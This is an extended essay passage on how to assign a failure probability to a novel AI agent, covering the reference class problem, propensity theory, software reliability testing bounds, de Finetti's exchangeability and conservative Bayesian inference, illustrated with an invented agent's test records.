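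Here Cheng's proposal gives the same answer as Kyburg's rule, but for a better reason, which is that the narrow class would probably predict worse. The two would have disagreed if two of the 20 tasks had failed, with the developer's total still at 100. The extra rate would then have improved the fit by 3.4 points, enough for the insurer to use 10% under Akaike's criterion. Kyburg's rule would still have given about 2%. So would the Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative that imposes a penalty of about 11 points for an extra rate in a data set of this size. The premium would then differ fivefold depending on which respectable formula the insurer preferred. Franklin accepts Akaike's criterion as one good option among several, but he doubts that it has a firm basis in theory.

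Franklin himself suggests a simpler rule, which is to use the class of cases that share every feature correlated with the outcome. This works if the class is large enough, but he offers no rule for a nearly empty class, which is what a novel system has. If no earlier agent had a certain feature, no data can show whether that feature correlates with failure, and no criterion can determine how much error would come from ignoring it. Regulators have the same difficulty when they must choose a class for a new rocket's first launch.

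Cheng conceded that nobody knows how to find the best class, but argued that a court only has to decide which of two proposed classes is better. If the developer proposes its own agents and the insurer proposes all agents, his method gives the developer a good argument for 2%, but it doesn't show that 2% is close to the new agent's rate.

### Many predictions at once

The problem becomes easier when somebody has to make thousands of predictions, although disagreement is common at that scale. Chang and colleagues describe a comparison of three established heart disease risk scores, in which the advice to at least 60% of the patients who might be given aspirin depended on which score the doctor used.

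*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) shows that two models need not go on disagreeing like this, because their disagreement can be used to test them. Suppose the insurer has two models that predict the agent's chance of failing each task. She collects the tasks on which the predictions differ by more than five percentage points and splits them by which model gives the higher figure. Say the larger group contains 2,000 tasks, on which the first model predicts 12% failures on average and the second 4%. The actual failure rate cannot be close to both. If the agent fails on 220 of the tasks, or 11%, the second model is wrong about this group, even though it may have passed every earlier check.

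The insurer then raises the second model's predictions for the group by seven percentage points, which reduces its average squared error, and starts again. Each correction removes at least a fixed amount of error, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end, which it does when the two models agree closely on nearly all tasks. Roth and Tolbert estimate that two reasonably good models would need about 800 rounds and 34,000 examples to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of cases. That is a modest amount of data for a hospital or a large lender.

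Roth and Tolbert also reject the philosopher Oliver Buchholz's suggestion that neural networks may avoid the reference class problem because they can use a very large number of features without overfitting. Equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same person, so Roth and Tolbert think a network's predictions still depend on an implicit choice of class.

Chang and colleagues go further and present reconciliation as a solution to the reference class problem. That claim is too strong for a single new system, because the method requires both sides to agree on the data, or at least on how to sample it. The developer and the insurer disagree about that when one wants to count only the developer's agents and the other wants to count all agents. The method also needs many cases with known outcomes, but when two analysts disagree about whether the agent has the file-deleting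 defect, there is only one case.

The analysts could publish models that cover thousands of systems and reconcile those. But under the result, the corrected models can still differ on a small share of cases, and a system unlike any of its predecessors could easily be one of them. It may not even belong to the population the data came from, in which case the result does not cover it. Even where the method works, *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* calls individual probabilities "fundamentally unknowable". Reconciliation could work well for the agent's million tasks, though, once customers have run some tens of thousands of them.

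### The same problem for beliefs

A version of this dispute has run for decades in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilists, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. But the process behind any belief fits many descriptions. In 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman discussed Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. Her process can be described as using her eyes, or as using her eyes in good light to identify a familiar kind of tree. People are right more often when they identify familiar trees in good light than when they use their eyes in general, so the reliability of Smith's process depends on the description.

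This is the generality problem. Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilism is incomplete without a principled way to choose the description of the process that produces a belief. Choosing the most specific description doesn't work, because it would fit only one occurrence. The process would then be either always right or always wrong, so every true belief would be justified, including lucky guesses.

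James Beebe replied in 2004 by borrowing Salmon's rule. He first grouped together processes that solve the same information-processing problem by the same procedure in the same kind of cognitive system. Within that group, the relevant process is the broadest homogeneous class that contains the belief. This explains why the light matters to Smith's belief and the day of the week doesn't. In 2013, however, Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argued that the rule either fails to pick out a single class or keeps dividing until each class contains only true beliefs or only false ones. In the second case, a belief would count as reliably formed exactly when it was true. Salmon's rule has the same problem with a deterministic program.

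The choice of description also matters for people who rely on AI. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in trusting a medical algorithm that nobody can see inside, provided it is reliable. A doctor who accepts this still has to decide which group of patients to judge its reliability on. The algorithm may have been right about 95% of all patients but 70% of those with a rare blood disorder, which her patient has.

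## The view that the rate is a property of the system

An insurer who chooses a class by rule still has to estimate the new agent's failure rate from the records of other agents. In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, or tendency, of the physical arrangement that produces an event, so it exists even without records.

Popper argued for this view with the example of a loaded die that lands on six in a quarter of a long series of throws. If somebody adds two or three throws of a fair die to the series, they barely change the frequency of sixes, but the chance of a six on those throws is surely one sixth, not one quarter. A frequentist can answer that the fair die's throws belong in a separate series. But that means sorting the throws by the die that produced them, so Popper concluded that the probability is a property of the arrangement for throwing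 a die, even if nobody throws that die again.

If he was right, the new agent can have a tendency to fail, just as a wine glass has a tendency to break, even if nobody has made another like it. The bankrupt company's rocket could likewise have had a 3% propensity to explode, although its failure frequency could only be 0 or 1.

Later philosophers disagreed about what has the propensity. In 1973, Ronald Giere assigned it to the single trial. On his view, a particular rocket on a particular morning has a tendency of a certain strength to explode. Donald Gillies assigned it to repeatable conditions and described it as a tendency to produce a certain frequency over many repetitions.

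Gillies's version is easier to test. If the developer claims a propensity of one failure in 1,000 and the agent fails on 50 of its first 1,000 tasks, the claim is almost certainly false. But his version assigns no objective probability to a one-off event, such as an accident that makes the developer withdraw the agent. Giere's version does assign one, but one launch can't test a propensity of 3%. And if the welds and the weather had already determined the outcome before ignition, the propensity was 0 or 1 rather than 3%.

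### A tendency under which conditions?

Hájek objected that propensities have a reference class problem too. A wine glass has one tendency to break when it falls on stone and another when it falls on carpet. The agent's next task can be described as a payment or, more narrowly, as a payment from a new customer. Each description has its own propensity, just as each class had its own frequency, so somebody still has to choose the conditions.

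Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, makes much the same point with the example of a healthy sixty-year-old man who is about to take two steps forward. If he is on the unprotected parapet of a 50-storey building, he will almost certainly die. If he is at a tram stop, facing the tracks, his risk of dying depends on how much of the time a tram is too close to stop. If he is on his own lawn, the only risk is that something like heart failure kills him in those few seconds.

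Popper later tried to avoid choosing between conditions by making a propensity depend on the whole physical situation, and David Miller extended this to the complete state of the world at that moment. This removes the choice, but the complete state of the world never occurs twice, so nobody can measure such a propensity. Hájek objected that we learn hardly anything about what probabilities are from theories that escape the reference class problem this way.

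His objection seems right, though limited, and it rules out a single failure rate that the agent has regardless of use. But it is a smaller problem for the developer than for John Smith's insurer, because the developer can choose the conditions and run the agent under them a thousand times, which nobody can do with John Smith.

### Random inputs to a fixed program

Software engineers use a similar idea, but most of them don't discuss the metaphysics. They start from the fact that an ordinary program is deterministic. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that a program that has failed on a particular input will always fail on it until somebody removes the fault. But nobody knows when the next such input will arrive, and he argues that this uncertainty is enough to make probabilities unavoidable.

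Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, turn this into a definition. Take every possible input and mark it 1 if the program's output is correct and 0 if it isn't. The marks never change, because the program never does. The program's probability of failure is the probability that an input drawn at random from its operational profile has a 0:

p = total probability of all the inputs on which the program fails

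Suppose the invented agent has the file-deleting defect and never fails otherwise. If one task in 20,000 involves a folder whose name triggers the defect, the failure rate is one in 20,000, even though nothing inside the agent happens by chance. For a customer whose folder names all trigger the defect, the rate is 100%.

This definition incorporates Hájek's point by assigning the rate to the program together with its pattern of use. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An engineer can calculate with such a rate whether or not propensities exist, and Ladkin thinks they don't. He calls a probability "an interpretation, not an inherence", meaning a number that people impose on a situation under certain rules.

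A rate of this kind can still be stable enough to be useful. Ladkin recalls that computer operators in the 1970s and 1980s, very few of whom were trained statisticians, knew from experience that every tenth or every sixth restart of their machine would hang. They began to suspect the hardware when the proportion changed.

### What a clean test run allows

The same definition explains where the agent's upper bound of about 3 failures in 1,000 came from. If the agent fails on a fraction p of tasks, it passes a randomly drawn task with probability 1 − p, and it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

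(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 clean tasks, the upper bound at the 95% level is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At the 99% level, the 3 becomes 4.6. To claim a rate below one in 1,000, an engineer therefore needs 3,000 clean trials at the 95% level or 4,600 at the 99% level, as in Ladkin and Littlewood's table.

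The derivation starts from a failure rate and gives the probability of a run without failures. Getting from a run without failures to the probability of a rate also requires a prior, so the derivation doesn't support their description of 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true.

The bound depends on several assumptions, besides the obvious one that the tests resemble real use.

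The draws have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 tests were really 100 tasks in ten different wordings, and the agent always passes or fails all ten wordings together. Then n is 100 and the bound is 3%. An agent that keeps notes about each customer between tasks also violates independence, because an early mistake can spoil later tasks. For programs with memory, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between one reset and the next as a single long input. If the 1,000 tasks came from 20 customers with 50 tasks each, there would be only 20 trials, and the upper bound on the share of customers who encounter a failure would be about 14%.

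The bound also holds only if the checker detects every failure. If it misses half of them at random, the true bound is twice as high, about 0.6%. If it never checks whether the original files still exist, the tests give no bound on how often the agent deletes them.

The system must also stay the same. Littlewood warns that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, so a cautious assessor should treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the trials since the last repair. One failure in 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.47% if the developer left the agent alone, but a repair would reset the count of trials to zero. This is awkward for AI products, which developers update all the time, because failure-free tests of last month's version give no 3/n bound for this month's. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering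 for Trustworthy AI Systems*, want to apply classical failure rates to such products, even though they assume that each update is supposed to make the product better than new.

Even when every assumption holds, the bound limits only how often the agent fails, and the agent may still have any number of defects that rarely cause failures. Littlewood cites a 1984 study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

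Engineers need another kind of probability for whether a program has any defect at all. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter from a 2017 book by Ladkin, describes a complex program paired with a very simple one that brings the equipment to a safe state if the complex one fails. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proved that the probability of both failing on the same demand is at most the complex program's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple program has any defect. If each is one in 1,000, the upper limit is one in a million. Ladkin then adds one in 100,000 for causes that disable both, such as a misunderstood requirement, and this makes up most of the total. The complex program's failure rate is a probability over inputs. Ladkin suggests reading the simple program's probability of a defect as the chance that a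 program of this size and function, built by these methods, is imperfect, which is a frequency in a reference class of other programs.

### The dispute over whether software fails at random

Many engineers reject these calculations, and industrial standards also differ on their use. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, includes a table of the number of failure-free trials needed for each level of reliability. The aviation standard DO-178C warns that the methods available when it was written did not give trustworthy results.

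In March 2015 Ladkin and Littlewood's paper set off a long argument on a mailing list for safety engineers. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, agreed that a program's environment is almost certainly random, but said that the software is not and therefore has no reliability. In his view, it either works in its context of use or it doesn't. Littlewood (2015), in the same thread, argued from the same facts that the program fails at random because it meets its faults at random. He pointed out that "stochastic" only means uncertain in time.

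Tudor returned to the subject in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). Daniels and Tudor argue against using a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure each time, like tosses of one coin, because for most software the probability is not the same each time. Suppose a program adds one to a counter on every run and gives a wrong answer when the counter returns to zero after 65,535. The program succeeds 65,535 times, and anyone watching would be very confident in it, but it is certain to fail on the next run.

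In another of their examples, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. They also mention hidden features, such as the flight simulator that Microsoft's programmers put into Excel 97, which a user could open with an unlikely series of keystrokes.

Ladkin replied that none of these examples meets the conditions of a Bernoulli process, so they show only that people can misuse one. Daniels and Tudor never say what counts as a trial. If a trial starts with all memory set to zero, as in some nuclear reactor shutdown systems, the counter never gets near 65,535. The date is an input to the leap-day program, and a clean record on past dates doesn't show what will happen on a new one. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake in *A Critical Response to a Recent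 Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022).

In the example of the counter, after 65,535 clean runs, 3/n gives an upper bound of about one failure in 22,000 runs. The program's long-run frequency is one failure in 65,536 runs, so the bound is correct as an average. But it is useless for predicting the next run, which is certain to fail. Von Mises's ban on gambling systems was meant to exclude this problem.

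Derek Jones sided with Daniels and Tudor. He wrote in *Two Preprints* that a Bernoulli process suits coin tosses and very simple systems, but that each mistake in a real program has its own probability of causing a failure. This doesn't seem to weaken the defenders' case, because if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed profile, each run has the same probability of meeting at least one of the mistakes, however much the mistakes differ.

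A better objection is that some inputs are hidden. An assessor has to recognise the date as an input before anybody has described the bug, which is harder than recognising it afterwards. Ladkin himself recounts a trial in the North Sea in which a team jammed GPS signals and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but one small component used it for timing.

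Attackers are another difficulty. Ladkin says that hidden features add to the failure rate if their triggers turn up at random, and he admits that modelling is difficult if they don't. An attacker who has found a way to make the agent empty a customer's account will use it every time. Douglas Jensen, who had worked on military systems for decades, told Littlewood on the mailing list that few failures in combat can realistically be treated as random, because combat is competitive and its events depend on each other. Littlewood answered that complicated processes sometimes produce simple patterns of failure. He had proved this for a program whose parts hand control to each other, but the proof did not cover deliberate attempts to make the program fail.

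Both sides agree that ordinary programs are deterministic, that their inputs arrive unpredictably, and that tests before release cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as those wanted for airliners, around one in a billion per hour. Even Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant probability of failure may be reasonable for a simple safety interlock without memory.

In 2015 they disagreed about whether a program can have a failure rate when all the randomness comes from outside it. That disagreement is mostly about words, since anyone who assigns the rate to the program and its use together can accept every fact that Tudor mentions. In 2022 they disagreed about whether the probability of failure stays the same from one trial to the next. Daniels and Tudor say this assumption is unwarranted in most cases, while Littlewood and Strigini say it is reasonable in many practical ones, such as the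 software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England. Demands on such a system may come a year apart, so one is unlikely to affect the next. The software only had to keep its failures below one in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it did.

The answer to the 2022 question depends on the system, and the defenders are less encouraging in their own papers than in their replies. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client with records of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, and explain why even these would probably prove nothing about a new use. Ladkin concludes in his chapter that the conditions make the standard's guidance "all but inapplicable in most cases for software". Daniels and Tudor seem right that real products rarely meet the conditions, but wrong to conclude that the method itself is flawed.

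The critics' alternative also has a reference class problem. They recommend formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, along with the aviation standard. They report that in nearly 30 years nobody has blamed the loss of a passenger aircraft on software built to that standard failing to meet its requirements. (The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes don't count, because the software met its requirements, which were faulty.) Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, and a vague one. To use it for the next aircraft, an engineer has to assume that the frequency of success among earlier programs built to the standard applies to a new one. So the critics, who reject a frequency counted over one program's inputs, still rely on one counted over other programs.

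Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a useful figure on some software but not all, so standards are unlikely to demand one. He imagines equipment that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical back-up both fail. C fails at a rate of one in 100,000 and the back-up at one in 100. Engineers often enter an absurdly low rate for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the part to improve. If they can only justify one in 100 for the program, the program and its back-up fail together at a rate of one in 10,000, ten times the rate for C, so the money should be spent on them instead. An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to show this.

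Ashmore also points out that a small program may not need sampling. His automated set-up ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 134 million possible inputs, and at that speed a 32-core machine could test them all in under four hours. The engineer would then know which inputs fail, and only their frequency in use would be uncertain. An agent that accepts any English sentence has too many possible inputs to test this way.

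### When the system itself draws at random

A language model usually has a source of chance that the programs in this dispute don't have. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one at random using those probabilities. The same request can therefore succeed once and fail the next time, even if the model hasn't changed.

Inputs then no longer divide into those that always fail and those that never do. Each task d has its own failure probability f(d), which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the overall rate is an average over tasks:

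p = sum over all tasks of (frequency of d) × f(d)

For an ordinary program, f(d) is always 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier definition. For one fixed task, f(d) is probably the closest thing in this field to Popper's propensity, since the developer can measure it by running the task repeatedly. f(d) still depends on the conditions, which now include the wording of the request and the "temperature", a setting that controls how much the draws vary.

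Ladkin and Littlewood require a program's output to depend on its input alone, and a model that samples does not meet this condition. This is fairly easy to fix, because computers generally produce their random draws from a starting number called a seed, which can be counted as part of the input. Given the same request, seed and surroundings, the agent should do the same thing again, apart from small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. If each test uses a fresh task and a fresh seed, the trials are independent and the 3/n bound still holds. Tudor's argument that the environment is random and the software is not would no longer fit, unless he counts the seed as part of the environment.

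The developer does have to design the tests differently. For example, two agents might each fail once in 1,000 tasks on average. The first always fails on one task in 1,000 and never on the others, while the second has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any task. Given 1,000 different tasks, each agent has a 37% chance of no failures. If the developer instead runs 100 tasks ten times each, the second agent still has a 37% chance, but the first now has a 90% chance, because the 100 tasks probably include none on which it fails. Repeating tasks gives a good estimate of f(d) for those tasks but can make the overall failure rate look much lower than it is.

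The difference also matters to customers who can see that a task has failed and can safely try it again. The second agent fails both attempts on only one task in a million, while the first always fails the retry.

Repairs are also harder to confirm. If an ordinary program fails on an input and then passes it after a repair, the developer knows that the program now handles that input. If the agent failed a task one time in ten before a repair, a single pass afterward is weak evidence that the repair worked, since the old version would have passed 90% of the time. The developer would need to see 29 passes in a row before the chance of the old version doing the same fell below 5%.

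## The view that the figure is a degree of belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that probabilities exist only in people's minds, so he thought it was a mistake to look for the true failure rate of anything. On his view, a probability measures how strongly a particular person expects something, and the bets that person would accept reveal how strong the expectation is. An engineer who gives the agent a 2% probability of failing its next task would be willing to buy or sell, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the agent fails.

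De Finetti required only that the engineer's prices be consistent with one another. If she charged 2 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar when the agent fails, and 97 cents for one that pays a dollar when it passes, a customer could buy both for 99 cents and collect a dollar whatever happened. The engineer would be certain to lose a cent. Prices that never expose her to a certain loss obey the usual rules of probability.

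People can bet on a single launch, or on whether the agent already has the file-deleting defect, so von Mises's ban on single cases no longer applies and nobody has to name a reference class. De Finetti then had to explain why people's bets should be related to how often things fail.

### Trials in any order

His explanation starts from the judgement that trials are exchangeable. An engineer who judges the agent's tasks exchangeable gives a failure followed by two passes the same probability as two passes followed by a failure. This doesn't mean she thinks the tasks are independent. If she did, a failure on the first task wouldn't change the probability she gives to a failure on the second, and she could never learn from tests.

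De Finetti proved that someone who judges an endless series of trials exchangeable must bet as if all of them had the same unknown failure rate p, with independent results once p is fixed. Her probability for any particular series with k failures in n trials is then

average of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over her prior beliefs about p

She will revise her bets in the same way as someone who thinks, as Popper did, that p is a real property of the agent, but she does not have to think so herself.

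Statisticians often use a beta distribution as the prior, because it makes the arithmetic easy. Beta(a, b) works roughly as if the engineer had already seen a failures and b passes. After k failures in n real trials, her probability that the next one fails is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable, is Beta(1, 1). An engineer who knows that the developer's earlier agents failed on about 2% of their tasks might prefer Beta(2, 98). The two priors give these probabilities of failure on the next task:

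| Prior | Before any tests | After 20 clean tasks | After 1,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 = 50% | 1/22 = 4.5% | 1/1,002 = 0.10% |
| Earlier agents, Beta(2, 98) | 2/100 = 2% | 2/120 = 1.7% | 2/1,100 = 0.18% |

The prior matters most when there are few tests. As tests are added, the gap between the two estimates shrinks from 48 percentage points to about 3, and then to less than a tenth of a point. But over the million customer tasks, the rates in the last column still imply about 1,000 expected failures under one prior and 1,800 under the other. More tests without a failure will not close this gap in relative terms, because the second figure approaches twice the first. The estimates converge only once failures appear. After 500 failures in the million customer tasks, they would differ by about 0.2% of the rate.

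The uniform prior also gives a probability that the failure rate exceeds the 3/n bound, which the bound alone does not give. Under this prior, 1,000 tasks without a failure leave a 5% probability that the rate is above 0.3%. Under Beta(2, 98), the same tests leave a probability of about 16%.

### When the order does matter

All of this depends on the judgement that the tasks are exchangeable, and no data can correct an engineer who is certain of it. Suppose the agent passes 500 tasks and then fails the next 500. Anybody looking at the log would conclude that something broke. But an engineer who treats every order as equally probable has to ignore the order, so with a uniform prior she puts the probability that the next task fails at 501/1,002, or one half.

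If she gives up the judgement that all the trials are exchangeable, her bets can still be coherent, but she no longer has a single rate to learn about and has to say how the trials differ. She might treat letters and payments as two separate groups, with trials exchangeable only within each group. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 clean tests were letters and 100 were payments. With a separate uniform prior for each group's failure rate, her probability that the next task fails is 1/902 for a letter and 1/102 for a payment. If half of the customers' million tasks are payments and the rest are letters, she should expect about 5,500 failures, compared with about 1,000 if she treated all the trials as exchangeable.

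Even if payments remain a tenth of the work, she should expect about 2,000 failures, twice as many as before, although the agent has passed the same tests. If she divided the tests into ten groups of 100, she would expect nearly 10,000. She therefore has to decide which differences between tasks matter, and the same question arose with Salmon's rule for choosing a class.

### Learning from other agents

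Partial pooling is a compromise between treating systems as identical and treating them as unrelated. It assumes that each system has its own failure rate and that all the rates come from a common distribution. A statistician estimates the average and spread of that distribution from the data. The more similar the systems' rates are, the more the estimate for a new system depends on data from the others rather than on its own tests.

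The developer's five earlier agents, for example, failed 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 times in 1,000 tasks each, an average rate of 2%. If the statistician subtracts the scatter that chance alone would produce, the remaining spread corresponds to a common distribution of about Beta(1.3, 65). The 5,000 earlier tasks therefore count for only about as much as 66 tasks run on the new agent itself. If the new agent then completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, its estimated rate is 0.12%. Simply adding those tasks to the earlier 5,000 would have given an estimate of 100 in 6,000, or 1.7%.

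Partial pooling is most useful when the new agent has had few tests. If it had failed one of its first 20 tasks, its own record would give a failure rate of 5%, and the pooled record would give 2%. Partial pooling would give 2.7%.

An estimate of the spread from so few systems can change a lot when one is left out. Suppose the developer argues that the agent with 50 failures was an early experiment and should not count. The other four have a lower average failure rate, 1.25%, but they are much more alike, so their record now counts for about 420 tasks instead of 66. Leaving out the worst agent therefore raises the new agent's estimated rate after its 1,000 clean tasks from 0.12% to 0.37%.

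Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, propose a model of this kind for safety-critical software, but leave to later research whether assessors could use it in practice. They also point out that nobody can be certain the current product isn't an anomaly compared with the earlier ones. In de Finetti's terms, the statistician has to judge the *agents* exchangeable, as well as the tasks within each agent.

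### The worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs

A safety assessor may not be able to defend any complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people who must state one may add assumptions that go beyond what they know. These may do no harm when data are plentiful, but when there are few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on them.

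In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, considers every prior that agrees with them, and reports the worst result any of those priors gives. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed a version of the method to examine some reasoning from the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. The reasoning seemed to be that if experts were fairly confident that the shutdown software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, they could claim the weaker figure of one in 1,000 and treat it as certain.

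An assessor may be able to state only one belief, for example that she is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0005. The worst prior compatible with this belief puts 99% of the probability at exactly 0.0005 and the remaining 1% at a rate of 1, where the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then about 1.05%, nearly all of it from the 1% of doubt. For the reasoning at Sizewell B to work without any tests, the experts would have needed 99.91% confidence in their claimed failure rate of one in 10,000.

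Tests help a great deal, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case for the 99% confident assessor falls from 1.05% to 0.057%. But it can never fall below 0.05%, because she has not said how probable any lower rate is.

To get further, she has to believe that the system may have no fault at all, meaning a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose she is 90% confident of this for the new agent, and says nothing about how often it would fail otherwise. If a faulty agent fails at rate z, then after 1,000 clean tasks her expected failure rate is

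0.1 × z(1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − z)¹⁰⁰⁰)

The top of the fraction is the probability that the agent is faulty, passes all the tests and then fails. The bottom is the probability that it passes all the tests, whether or not it is faulty. She can now try different values of z.

| Failure rate if the agent is faulty | Chance that a faulty agent passes all the tests | Probability of a fault after the tests | Expected failures in a million tasks |
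|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9.1% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9% | 39 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 0.05 |

A fault that causes frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and one that causes very rare failures adds little to the expected failure rate. The worst case lies in between, at a rate of about 1.04 in 1,000, and gives an expected rate of about 39 failures in a million tasks. Bishop and colleagues proved that spreading the 10% of doubt over several rates cannot give a higher expected failure rate than putting it all on the worst one.

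A prior that seems very pessimistic can lead to an optimistic estimate. Strigini and Povyakalo discuss an assessor who has some belief that an agent is fault-free and a uniform prior over its failure rate if it is not. Before any tests, she expects a faulty agent to fail half its tasks. But such an agent would hardly ever pass 1,000 tests, so after a clean run she is almost certain that there is no fault. If her initial belief in fault-freeness was 90%, she would then expect about one failure in nine million tasks, a rate about 350 times lower than the worst case.

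### A different worst case for each question

The figure of 39 in a million also cannot be used to answer every question about the agent. The assessor is at least 90% confident that the agent never fails, so the chance of a million tasks without a failure must be at least 90%. An insurer who calculated that chance by raising 1 − 0.000039 to the power of a million would get practically zero. Bishop and colleagues warn against this mistake, because the worst prior differs from question to question.

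For the insurer's question, the worst prior gives just over 90%, so the 1,000 tests have added almost nothing to the original belief. They help much more when predicting a shorter period. In an example from Strigini and Povyakalo, a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure in a critical system. If the assessor was 50% confident beforehand that the system had no fault, the chance of another year without one is above 80%, even in the worst case.

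A single failure destroys the argument, because a system that has failed is not fault-free. The 90% belief drops to zero, and the assessor said nothing about how often a faulty system would fail. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because when a supposedly faultless safety product fails, the usual response is to withdraw it and look for the fault. That response is sensible for a reactor's shutdown system but much less useful for an AI agent that everybody expects to make occasional mistakes.

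Zhao and colleagues therefore extended the method to self-driving cars, for which an assessor has to allow for some accidents. She states how confident she was before road testing that the accident rate was below an engineering target, rather than that the car was perfect. She also states the lowest accident rate any car could achieve, which is above zero because a tyre can always burst. The method then calculates the least confidence she can have that the car meets a required accident rate, given the number of accidents and miles driven in testing.

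### What could justify the 90%?

Nearly all the benefit in the agent's example comes from the belief that the agent has no faults. If that belief is 50% instead of 90%, the worst case rises from 39 failures in a million tasks to about 280. At 10%, it rises to about 1,100, slightly worse than the figure from the uniform prior, which included no such belief.

Engineers developed these claims for very simple programs. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) hold that their simple channel may be perfect because of its "extreme simplicity and extensive analysis". *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* also concerns software simple enough to be "possibly perfect". Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who reasons that a system's makers may have got it completely right because it does very little,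 has a simple design and has passed some formal verification.

A 90% belief that a general-purpose agent built on a large trained model never fails at anything seems indefensible. The model's developer did not write out the rules it follows, and Zhao and colleagues note that despite intense research, engineers still cannot prove such designs correct. If the agent picks its words at random, being fault-free would also require a failure probability of exactly zero on every possible task.

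A narrower claim might be defensible. The developer could put a small conventional program between the agent and the customer's files to refuse any command that would delete an original. Engineers could analyse that program fully and perhaps be 90% confident in it, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for the simple systems that bring a self-driving car to a safe stop. But this confidence would apply only to deleted files, not to wrong payments.

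Strigini and Povyakalo mention two other kinds of evidence. The same organisation may have used the same process to make similar products that turned out to have no faults, or it may know what share of all faults its checks catch. Both require records that most organisations don't have. Also, no one can know that an old product has no faults, only that it has run for a long time without a failure.

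One suggestion is to replace a rate of zero with a very small one. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the agent's failure rate is one in a million, rather than 90% confident that it is zero. The worst-case expected number of failures in a million tasks rises only from 39 to about 40. But the guaranteed chance of completing all million tasks without a failure drops from 90% to about 33%, so a very small rate is not a safe substitute for zero over a long future.

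Expert judgement is a weak basis too. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that weather forecasters and bookmakers are good at giving probabilities because they make predictions daily and soon learn whether they were right. Experts in critical software see comparatively few products and rarely find out the true failure rate of a good one.

In principle, we can check degrees of belief against frequencies. *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) cites the statistician Donald Rubin's view that Bayesian methods produce inferences and frequentist methods evaluate them, so the two can work together. If an assessor gives each of 100 programs a 90% probability of being fault-free, about 90 of them should turn out to have no faults. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to validate the theory that uses such confidence to predict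 failure-free operation. He thought the theory was necessary because good critical software should show hardly any faults or failures to count.

### The reference class returns

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that rival theories of probability also have the problem, but this applies only to theories informative enough to guide reasoning and decisions. De Finetti's theory in its pure form avoids the problem because it requires only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent. An engineer with the prior Beta(1, 1,000,000) is almost certain that the agent is safe before she has tested it. Another with the prior Beta(1,000,000, 1) is almost certain that it will fail, and will still think so after it completes 1,000 tasks without a failure. Both engineers are coherent, so the theory permits either prior. A customer who hears either engineer's figure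 learns hardly anything about the agent, because the figure mostly reflects the engineer's prior.

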